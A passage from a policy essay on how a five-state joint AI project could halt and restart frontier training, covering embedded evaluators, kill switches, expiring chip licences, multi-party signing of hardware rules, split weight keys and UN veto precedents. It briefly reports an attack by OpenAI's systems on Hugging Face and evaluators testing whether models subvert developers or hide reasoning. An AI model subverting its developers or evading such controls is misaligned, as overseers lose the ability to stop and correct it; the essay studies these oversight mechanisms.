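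Measurable thresholds are more predictable, and *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed tying pauses to them. A developer would pause when its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The original agreement would include the terms for restarting, which later drafts often neglect.

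The weak point of a restart condition based on tests is the quality of the tests. Finke describes a 2025 experiment on a system that blocked harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A project that had used the first result as its restart condition would have resumed too early.

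A threshold for ending a halt needs a written method of measurement as well as a number, and somebody must have the authority to interpret it, because even a careful measurement can depend on choices that reasonable people would make differently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and reported that the result depended heavily on its own analytical choices.

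### Assessors inside the laboratories

The obvious candidates for that role have recently gained better access. Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 to help close the gap between what outsiders and the company know, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain categories. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

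A restart decision would be hard even for well-informed groups that agree about the danger, because they can still disagree about whether a model has crossed an agreed line. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, as the company had concluded, but those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. If that threshold had controlled a halt, whether training could continue would have depended on how that disagreement was resolved.

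Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A joint project could do better, because its members own the work and could all read the full report under secrecy rules. A state that suspected another of leaking secrets might resist sharing the full report, but a member can hardly cast an informed vote to resume from a redacted one.

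The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

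Apollo's assignment is nonetheless close to what D would need. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The members could make these claims the conditions for relaxing a halt over hidden behaviour. Cotra, of METR, doubts that the field is ready for such verification. She argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to confirm or refute, that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and that evaluators should first produce and publish much more evidence.

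Time is another constraint. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. Neither would fit into a two-week halt. Assessors who already knew the system might be able to answer a narrow question in two weeks, so the project should have them in place before a run starts. They should also see earlier versions of the model, not just the latest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

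### The whaling pause that became permanent

For four decades, whaling states have faced a difficult rule for restarting commercial whaling. Each member of the International Whaling Commission has one vote, and changing the binding catch limits takes three quarters of those voting, according to Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst, Washington, 02-12-1946* (1946), a Dutch government copy of the whaling convention. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1986 season.

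The whaling moratorium was meant to be provisional. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required the Commission to complete a comprehensive assessment and consider other catch limits by 1990. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* calls the measure a pause and explains that better science might have allowed limits above zero for some stocks. But the amendments did not specify what would happen if members disagreed after the assessment, so the limits stayed at zero.

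Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 in 2006 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary". Changing the catch limits would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so 17 states could have kept the ban in place against the other 48. The Commission had endorsed a method for calculating sustainable catches in 1994, so the science was no longer the main obstacle, but members never agreed on the inspection scheme to go with it.

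Some members had also come to oppose whaling in principle, so better population estimates could not change their minds. An AI project may have the same problem if D really objects to more capable AI of any kind. D could then ask for another test after each clean result, and the others could not easily tell whether it was being careful or would never agree.

Norway and Iceland hunted whales under formal objections to the ban, and Japan hunted under an exemption for scientific research until it left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The members most affected by a restriction may therefore gradually drop out of it if they cannot lift it. The Commission also grew from 14 member governments in 1972 to 37 at the 1982 meeting, and countries that did not hunt whales could join. The five states should decide whether a member that joins during a halt can vote on ending it.

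### Antarctic mining and the missing rulebook

The Antarctic mining ban has a much more detailed restart rule. A convention negotiated in 1988 would have required a commission to agree by consensus before opening an area to exploration and development, which is close to requiring consensus for a scaling step. The convention never entered into force because Australia and France turned against it in 1989. Opponents feared that even strict rules would make mining more likely by giving companies a procedure to follow. A cautious state might object to a well-designed scaling procedure for the same reason.

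The Madrid Protocol of 1991 banned mining in Antarctica, except for scientific research. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of all the consultative parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic decisions. After that, any of them can request a review conference. A change would need a majority at the conference, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones, so each of those keeps a veto. If an approved change has not taken effect after three years, a state can leave the protocol with two years' notice.

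The parties also cannot lift the ban until a binding system for regulating mining is in force. An AI project could adopt a similar condition. If D halted a run because the monitoring was inadequate, the run would stay halted until better monitoring was working, even if most members wanted to resume it sooner. But D must not be able to veto the new monitoring system, or it could keep the run halted indefinitely.

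Nobody has mined Antarctica under these rules, but this is weak evidence that the ban would survive strong pressure, because mining there would be extremely expensive. A half-trained frontier model, by contrast, may be worth billions to the states that paid for it.

### Loosening a restriction in stages

Members could end a halt in stages. Finke imagines gradually raising a cap on computing power, and the five states could restart a run the same way, perhaps allowing a tenth of the remaining computation before the next review. Each stage would produce evidence about the actual system that tests on a frozen copy may not provide. A mistaken restart would also do less harm if the system became dangerous gradually. D might accept a small step even if it would refuse to release the whole run.

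But each stage needs its own decision, so the chance of needless delay grows with the number of stages. With the earlier figures, a safe run passes four stages without being blocked only 12 percent of the time if all five members must agree at each one, compared with 71 percent if four votes are enough. More stages also give members more occasions to bargain. And capabilities may not grow in proportion to computing power, so a stage that adds little computing power could contain most of the danger.

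A cap can also loosen without a vote. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap left unchanged for two years would permit systems that would have needed nine times as much computation when it was set. Members still arguing over a tenfold increase might find that better methods had already produced nearly the same gain in capability. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well, but a project set up to build frontier AI could hardly do that. It could instead define the stages partly by capability test scores, as with the original approval for a run.

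A rule that allowed loosening only in stages would be too rigid if it also applied to corrections. If engineers find that a faulty test caused the halt, the project could return directly to the stage it had already reached. Loosening in stages makes more sense after a real alarm, or for work beyond anything the members have approved. Tightening should remain quick in either case, with any one member able to send the project back a stage for two weeks.

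## Making a halt take physical effect

D's vote to halt the run takes effect only when somebody or something stops the chips. The members could rely on inspectors who withhold approval, on cutting the power, on kill switches in the data centre, or on chips that work only while they have current signed permission. The first three need little new technology, but they depend on people at the site, and the state that hosts the computers may refuse to comply. Chips that need permission would depend less on the host, but in 2026 they exist mainly as designs.

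### Inspectors, power and kill switches

Inspectors have the most control before a run starts, as in the MIRI draft, where a large run cannot begin without two signatures. Once a run has started, they can stop it by withholding approval only if it needs new approval to continue. The five states could therefore approve a run in stages and have their inspectors sign for each stage on site.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of such tools. "High" means that no technological hurdles remain, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. They gave a high grade to inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres and to data-centre controls such as kill switches, and a low grade to controls built into the chips.

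The simplest way to stop a run is to cut power to its hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes disconnecting a data centre from both its main and its backup supply. Because this also stops everything else in the building, the paper advises against housing AI chips with other important computers. Operators could instead unplug only certain servers.

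The five states would have another reason to separate their machines, because evaluators need working chips to test the half-trained model during a halt. A power cut should therefore stop the training cluster but not a smaller one reserved for tests. Unless the danger is immediate, engineers should save the model before the power is cut.

Kill switches would let members cut the power or lock the chips without sending anyone to the site. Forethought wants every founder's leaders to have access to them, but concedes in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might not accept this. Forethought suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy that share if it thinks others are breaking the agreement.

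This version would give the five states very unequal powers. If each owned chips in proportion to its payments, A could destroy 40 percent of them, but D could destroy only 10 percent, and the others could then finish the run on the remaining chips in about 11 percent more time. Destroying chips is also irreversible, so while it might deter a betrayal, it would be a bad response to a doubtful test result.

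### Permission that runs out

Under offline licensing, a chip stops unless someone keeps allowing it to run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that manufacturers could install through firmware, the low-level software built into a device. The licence is a small file that lets one specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. When the cycles run out, the chip stops until it receives another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

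Digital signatures prevent the chip's owner from writing its own licences. Each authority has a private key, a secret number that it needs to sign a licence. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, or perhaps from two thirds of them.

The chips' permission to run needs to expire because an order to stop can't be relied on to reach them. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal may never reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. If the chip stops whenever it lacks permission, isolating it makes it stop sooner because it can't receive new permission.

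That design would build thousands of small security circuits into future AI chips, each controlling something the chip needs in order to compute. Each circuit generates a new random number that the licence must match, so an old licence won't work. On a chip like Nvidia's H100, 10,000 of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 percent of the area. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip, which should make this design much harder to bypass than firmware on existing chips. Every design of this kind remains vulnerable to anyone who has the hardware and enough money and skill.

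Licensing has commercial precedents. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences that unlock functions of chips they already have. But the paper describes research on licences for AI chips as nascent. It also lists the joint issuing of licences by several parties, which a joint project would depend on, as an open question.

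### The signing scheme of Aarne and Petrie

The most detailed proposal for joint control comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their devices, called flexHEGs, would pair each AI chip with a guarantee processor that checks what the chip is doing against a set of rules, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. The rules might, for example, prevent training above a certain size unless the model has passed safety checks. States would control the rules as follows:

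1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, in each device.
2. The approvers write any change to the rules as a firmware update. The device installs it only if every approver has signed.
3. Each update has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which a clock on the device tracks. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that approvers could correct bugs quickly.
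4. If an update expires and the owner has not installed a new one, the device locks or falls back on a simpler set of rules.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

The expiry dates are there to make owners install new rules. Without them, an owner who disliked a new restriction could keep the old version indefinitely.

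But expiry dates create a new problem, so Aarne and Petrie add the extension. If every update needed every signature and nobody could extend the old one, a single approver could lock all the devices by refusing to sign. They worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign any update, then carry on alone.

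The extension also has a weakness. Suppose all five states agree on a stricter update, but any one of them can extend the old version. B could publicly sign the new rules, secretly extend the old ones and use them in some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies: requiring more signatures for an extension, having devices prove which version they are running, and keeping each approver's key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the third remedy to further research.

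Requiring a majority makes secret extensions harder but doesn't completely remove the hostage problem. Any two of three approvers, or any three of five, could still refuse an extension and make demands of the others.

The drawback for D is that no member can halt the run alone under this scheme. If D refuses to sign the next update, A, B and C can extend the current one and the run continues. D can prevent the others from loosening the rules, which gives it a say over scaling steps that the current rules forbid, but it cannot stop anything the rules already allow.

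Requiring every member's signature also turns consensus into unanimity, because a state that abstained in the meeting still has to sign before a chip will accept the change. The agreement should therefore require each member to sign within a few days unless it has formally objected.

### When new restrictions need every signature

Requiring every signature prevents a group of rivals from imposing rules on a state. Aarne and Petrie point out that it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the level of caution, because no new restriction can pass until that approver agrees the risk justifies it.

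Suppose each of the five states would sign a tighter cap on training only if it thought the chance of danger was above some threshold. The threshold is 1 percent for D, 5 percent for A, C and E, and 20 percent for B. If all five put the chance at 10 percent, four sign but B does not, so the old cap stays. A sixth member could raise the threshold for action above 20 percent but could never lower it. Adding approvers therefore tends to make new restrictions harder to adopt, as well as slower to agree.

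When the members want to loosen a rule, the outcome depends instead on how cautious D is. The rules the devices start with therefore matter a great deal. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive. After a serious incident, for instance, states might ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and then add exceptions. This would suit D, but the approvers could not add a restriction if they later discovered a new danger, or force owners to fix a security flaw in the original version.

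The main alternative is *k*-of-*n* signing. If four of five signatures were enough, B alone could not block the tighter cap. But the other four could also sign a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by B, perhaps to force B to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules alone. A might well insist on this in the five-state project.

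### Embracing veto power

Aarne and Petrie also give the opposite argument, under the heading "Embracing Veto Power". Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps developing it should require the continuing consent of all the main parties. There would then be no majority extension, and any approver could stop the work by not signing.

Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if chips for research and development were separate from those that run finished models, particularly in critical systems. A veto could then stop the research chips without disrupting hospitals or power grids. They have the whole industry in mind, but the idea seems more practical for a joint project, because D's refusal would stop one project's training cluster instead of every advanced AI chip in the world.

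A fallback ruleset would make a veto less drastic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, describes "baseline rulesets", which are simple and fairly restrictive rules that a device returns to when its licence or full ruleset expires. Small computations would always remain possible, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. They argue that if the baseline allowed most uses other than frontier research, the approvers might not need an extension. States might also accept *k*-of-*n* signing more readily, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could use the baseline instead. But major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and early versions of the technology may not be able to support a baseline.

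The five states should draft such a baseline to permit an agreed set of tests on a limited number of chips. Rules that allowed only small computations might prevent evaluators from running the half-trained model, which would defeat the purpose of the halt.

Signed rules could also make a betrayal worse. If one state found a way to bypass them on many chips, it could build up a lead in the time the others needed to free their own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone, in which states prove what they are doing but can stop complying at any time, would probably be more stable between rivals. This risk is smaller for a project that runs on shared machines, as long as no member has a large stock of chips elsewhere.

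### The wait and the missing key

A withheld signature has no effect until the current permission expires. If D decides to halt at a random moment during a three-month permission, the average wait is about six weeks and the longest is three months. The two-week halt suggested earlier would then be almost useless, because the permission would expire during only about 15 percent of such halts. The average wait falls to three and a half days with a one-week permission and to twelve hours with a one-day permission.

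Shorter permissions need more signings, and each signing can fail by accident. Suppose each of five key-holders is available 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are available is 0.99⁵ = 0.951, so five-of-five signing fails 4.9 percent of the time. Four-of-five signing fails only if at least two are missing, which happens 0.1 percent of the time.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Who can stop the run by not signing | Signings that fail by accident |
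| --- | --- | --- |
| Five of five | Any one member | 4.9% |
| Four of five | Any two members | 0.1% |
| Three of five | Any three members | 0.001% |
| One of five | Only all five together | About one in 10 billion |

Aarne and Petrie mention the one-signature version as a safeguard against abuse, since a chip would stop only if every authorised state refused it a licence. Letting any single member halt the project requires the five-signature version, which is the least reliable. If the members sign once a quarter, at least one signing fails by accident in 18 percent of years. If they sign every week, this happens in 93 percent of years, compared with 5 percent if only four of the five signatures are needed.

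Signing early would prevent most of these failures. If the members started three days before the permission expired, and each key-holder had an independent 99 percent chance of being available each day, about five signings in a million would fail. Real outages often last longer than a day and can affect several states at once, so the actual failure rate would be higher. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days to give operators time to restore a broken connection, perhaps by satellite or by carrying the files by hand. That probably rules out permissions lasting only a few hours.

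The chips' signature requirement also has to match the voting rule. If D's halt is supposed to end after two weeks unless another member seconds it, but the chips always need five signatures, D can break the agreement and keep the run stopped indefinitely by withholding its signature. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that different updates could require different approvers and depend on other conditions. The five states could then require five signatures each week, but only four for the rest of the stage once the chips had been idle for two weeks. D could stop the run alone for two weeks, and a lost key would stop it for no longer than that.

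In an ordinary halt, staff would stop the run as soon as D gave the order, without waiting for the permission to expire. The expiring permission would be a backup in case somebody ignored the order.

### Splitting the weights

Stopping the chips doesn't prevent someone from using a model the project has already saved. Forethought would therefore encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and in its footnotes it suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for splitting a secret. In practice, the members would probably encrypt the weights and split only the key, which is much shorter.

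For example, suppose the key is the number 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and has a random slope, say 3. A receives the line's height after one step, which is 10. B receives its height after two steps, which is 13, and C receives its height after three, which is 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and follow it back to 7. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could start at any height. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing.) If recovery should take three members, the designer uses a parabola, and in general a curve of degree *k* − 1 requires *k* members.

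If the five states used a four-of-five split, any two of them could keep a saved model locked. A five-of-five split would let D do so alone, but if any state permanently lost its share and had no backup, the project would lose the model and possibly months of work. Signatures don't carry this risk, because a missing one only delays the project.

Splitting protects a stored model but not one in use. During training, the chips need the weights in usable form and constantly update them. Once the members combine their shares to run a finished model, whoever controls the machines might be able to keep a copy. The method would therefore be most useful for enforcing the restart rule. When D called a halt, engineers would save the half-trained model in encrypted form and delete all other copies. Nobody could then resume training from it without enough shares, though the members would still have to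 check that no unencrypted copy remained.

### How outsiders could check

Outsiders can confirm a complete shutdown fairly easily. According to Scher and Thiergart, outsiders could measure the data centre's power draw, find out how much power it can generate on site, and perhaps use thermal imaging to see whether it is still giving off heat. If only some chips are off, cameras or visiting inspectors can confirm that. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so an operator could prove that they were idle by stacking them on a table.

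A partial halt is harder to check because the chips still draw power if the project stops training but keeps running finished models. Large training runs have recognisable patterns of power use. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts, but Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise such swings at little cost.

They consider limits on the connections between chips more promising. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, while running a finished model needs only dozens or perhaps a few hundred closely connected chips. Inspectors could have the operator divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with enough capacity between groups to pass text but not to train efficiently. Cameras would then show whether anyone reconnected the groups. Scher and Thiergart estimated that these limits would take at most a year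 or two to develop, though better methods for training across distant machines could make them less effective.

Checking exactly what the chips have computed would take longer. An inspector could repeat small parts of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak secrets, but Scher and Thiergart thought such a facility might take one to six years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special verification hardware and a data centre that each side has checked.

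None of these methods would detect a copy of the model running elsewhere. Members would also need a record of where their advanced chips are, and security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving the site.

### How soon the chips could be ready

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a basic firmware licence could reach existing chips within a year, and that chips with stronger hardware protection would take two to four years. Work since then seems to have produced mostly proposals. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose combining licences, limits on computation and chip tracking in a global "pause button", but they concede that some of the tools, particularly those that modify hardware, are not ready for use.

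Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee processors to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole change would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started in January 2027, it would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. A joint project might not have to wait that long, because it would need the new devices only in its own data centres. It could also add separate components to chips it already had, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such version in less than two years.

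Governments have so far focused far more on where chips are than on whether they may run. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering as part of its annual defence bill, would require exporters to use some method of detecting diverted chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic inspections would satisfy the version a House committee passed in March, and that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

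The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called even location checks "potentially infeasible", but representatives of Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated one kind of check on H100 chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would tighten its export safeguards, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026).

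Reuters reported that Foster intended to propose rules that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which is much closer to what a joint project would need. But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a draft of the Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves controls such as slowing chips for a later study.

A joint project that started training in 2027 would therefore have to rely on staff, cameras and power switches at first. It could still make a signed-permission feature a condition of its chip purchases, because a large customer may get that feature before a new law would require it.

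## Judging the risk of paralysis

If D can stop the chips, so can each of the other four states. Critics of such a rule expect that little would get done, and they usually cite the UN Security Council. The comparison is partly fair, because bodies in which one state can block a decision do get stuck, some for decades. The harm depends on what continues while they are stuck.

### Five states with a veto

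Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the Council's voting rule. Non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires unanimity among the five permanent members, with all of them voting in favour. By long practice, however, an abstention does not block a resolution, so the five need only consensus, meaning that none of them votes against.

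Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that any member of the League of Nations' Council could block action, which led to gridlock. In 1945 the UN's founders chose a less restrictive rule and gave the veto only to the strongest states. Smaller countries objected even to that, but the major powers replied that they could not accept a duty to keep the peace through decisions they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a US senator, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the other delegates what defeating the veto would mean. The major powers made the veto a condition of joining, and A might set a similar condition for joining an AI project.

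The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). That count excludes two vetoes cast in private meetings whose records do not name the state that cast them.

| State | Before 1990 | From 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total | Of these, on applications to join the UN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
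| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All five | 232 | 88 | 320 | 60 |

Russia and China have since vetoed the renewal of the Iran sanctions panel, and Russia alone vetoed a draft on Western Sahara, so the total is now at least 323.

The Security Council's veto rule has stayed the same, but the amount of deadlock has varied. Vetoes stopped only ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. By Security Council Report's figures, they stopped 30 drafts in the 25 years to 2014 and 37 in the next ten, about three times the earlier rate. Relations between the five permanent members seem to matter at least as much as the voting rule. An AI project founded by close allies could therefore work well for years and then deadlock when two of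 them fell out, even if its rules hadn't changed.

### What the veto stops and what gets through

Since 2011 Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria, ten of them together with China. The United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel, including against drafts that called for a ceasefire in Gaza. Fighting continued in both Syria and Gaza after these vetoes.

The UN Security Council still passes many resolutions despite the veto. It adopted 46 in 2024, when vetoes stopped seven drafts, the most since 1986. It made some significant decisions even during the Cold War. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, but the Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. These figures understate the veto's effect, though, because diplomats often drop or weaken a draft once they know a permanent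 member will oppose it.

A veto can also end something that is already running. The UN had kept a peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara for 35 years when its mandate came up for renewal in October 2026. The United States proposed closing the mission on 30 April 2027 and replacing it with a political one, while Russia proposed extending it for a year. Russia vetoed the American draft (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The Russian draft then failed, with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. With no renewal agreed, the mandate expired the next day, although both drafts would have kept the peacekeepers there for at least another six months.

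The same thing could happen to a training run whose approval lapses on a fixed date. B might want to extend the approval by a year, and D by six months with extra tests. If each blocked the other's proposal, the run would stop, even though both preferred that it continue. The members could avoid this by agreeing that the shorter extension takes effect whenever everyone supports one at least that long.

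### Ways around a veto

The best-known way around the veto in the UN Security Council is a General Assembly resolution called Uniting for Peace, passed in November 1950 when the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War. It lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace if the permanent members disagree and the Council fails to act. Nine Council members can refer the matter to the Assembly, because the vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed, or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session itself. The Assembly can then pass a recommendation with two thirds of those voting, but it cannot oblige anyone to follow it.

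The results have depended on whether powerful states backed the recommendation. In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly created the first large UN peacekeeping force, and both countries withdrew under heavy American pressure. In the same weeks the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. The Security Council has referred eight matters to the Assembly in this way, most recently Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Assembly later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up six months afterwards, but it could not enforce its demand that Russia return deported Ukrainian children.

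Since April 2022, every veto has also triggered a debate in the Assembly within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. The state that cast the veto may speak first and does not have to explain itself, but by March 2026 every such state had chosen to speak. The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. They have made vetoes more public but apparently no rarer, since vetoes peaked in 2024, two years after the rule began. Supporters can point to little more than Denmark's suggestion that pressure from the ten elected members may have helped restore an aid operation in Syria after a Russian veto in 2022. When the Assembly debated the veto on the Iran panel in October 2026, its president said the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council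 veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

Voluntary restraint has a similar record. 107 states support a pledge led by France and Mexico not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 130 have signed a broader code of conduct. Among the permanent members, only France supports the pledge, and only France and the United Kingdom support the code. Neither has used its veto since December 1989, so the only permanent members to commit to restraint are the two that were already exercising it.

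Article 27 requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. An AI project will probably want a similar rule, for instance to keep B from voting on an inspection of B's data centre. The secretariat should leave B's vote out of the count rather than trust B to abstain.

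Removing the veto altogether would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. The founders of an AI project face the same problem if changing the voting rule requires consensus, because a member that benefits from paralysis can block the change. They could agree at the start that four of the five members can shorten or suspend the single-member halt after, say, two years of experience. D would want some protection, perhaps a guarantee that any such change would not apply to a halt already under way.

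### The Baruch Plan

States argued over vetoes in the control of a dangerous technology as early as 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon and inspect the rest. That June, Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had appointed to present the plan, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking the agreement.

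Baruch reasoned that the Security Council would decide on penalties, and that its permanent members were the most likely serious violators. If the Soviet Union could veto action against itself, the other states would have given up their own weapons programmes in return for a promise that nobody could enforce. He proposed to abolish the veto only for these penalties.

The Soviet Union had reasons to refuse. The UN then had a pro-Western majority, so without a veto the Soviet Union expected to lose any vote on whether it had cheated. It also disliked that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while foreign inspectors would already be surveying Soviet industry. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and that the veto remain.

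At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could achieve little without Soviet consent. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have endorsed the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first bomb.

Baruch's plan might have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and might have rejected any plan that left the Americans ahead. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch's plan drew, thought the demand for guaranteed punishment only gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. If a major power broke the agreement, the others would have to choose between accepting the breach and going to war, whatever the voting rule.

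Baruch's distinction between the decisions still seems useful for an AI project, because D's power to block a larger run protects D from a danger the others may have missed, whereas being able to block the response to its own secret training run would protect only D. But Acheson's objection applies to A, which could perhaps carry on alone. Letting the other four vote to punish A would matter only if they could withhold something, such as chip-making equipment or their shares of an encryption key.

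### Consensus in disarmament talks

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, is a purer case of consensus because any member can block any decision. It negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and, by 1996, the text of the nuclear test-ban treaty, but it has completed no treaty since.

The Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance. Each year the members must agree on a new programme of work before they can negotiate. In 2009 they agreed on one that included talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out, because such a ban would have left India with a larger stockpile, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. Security Council members, by contrast, can at least vote on an agenda without a veto. The AI project should likewise let a majority set agendas, appoint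 chairs and call meetings.

Majorities have sometimes taken a blocked treaty to another forum. When India refused to let the Conference adopt the test-ban treaty in 1996, Australia brought the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, but the Assembly adopted it within a week. That treaty did not need the objectors' participation and took effect the following year, although neither Russia nor the United States has ratified it.

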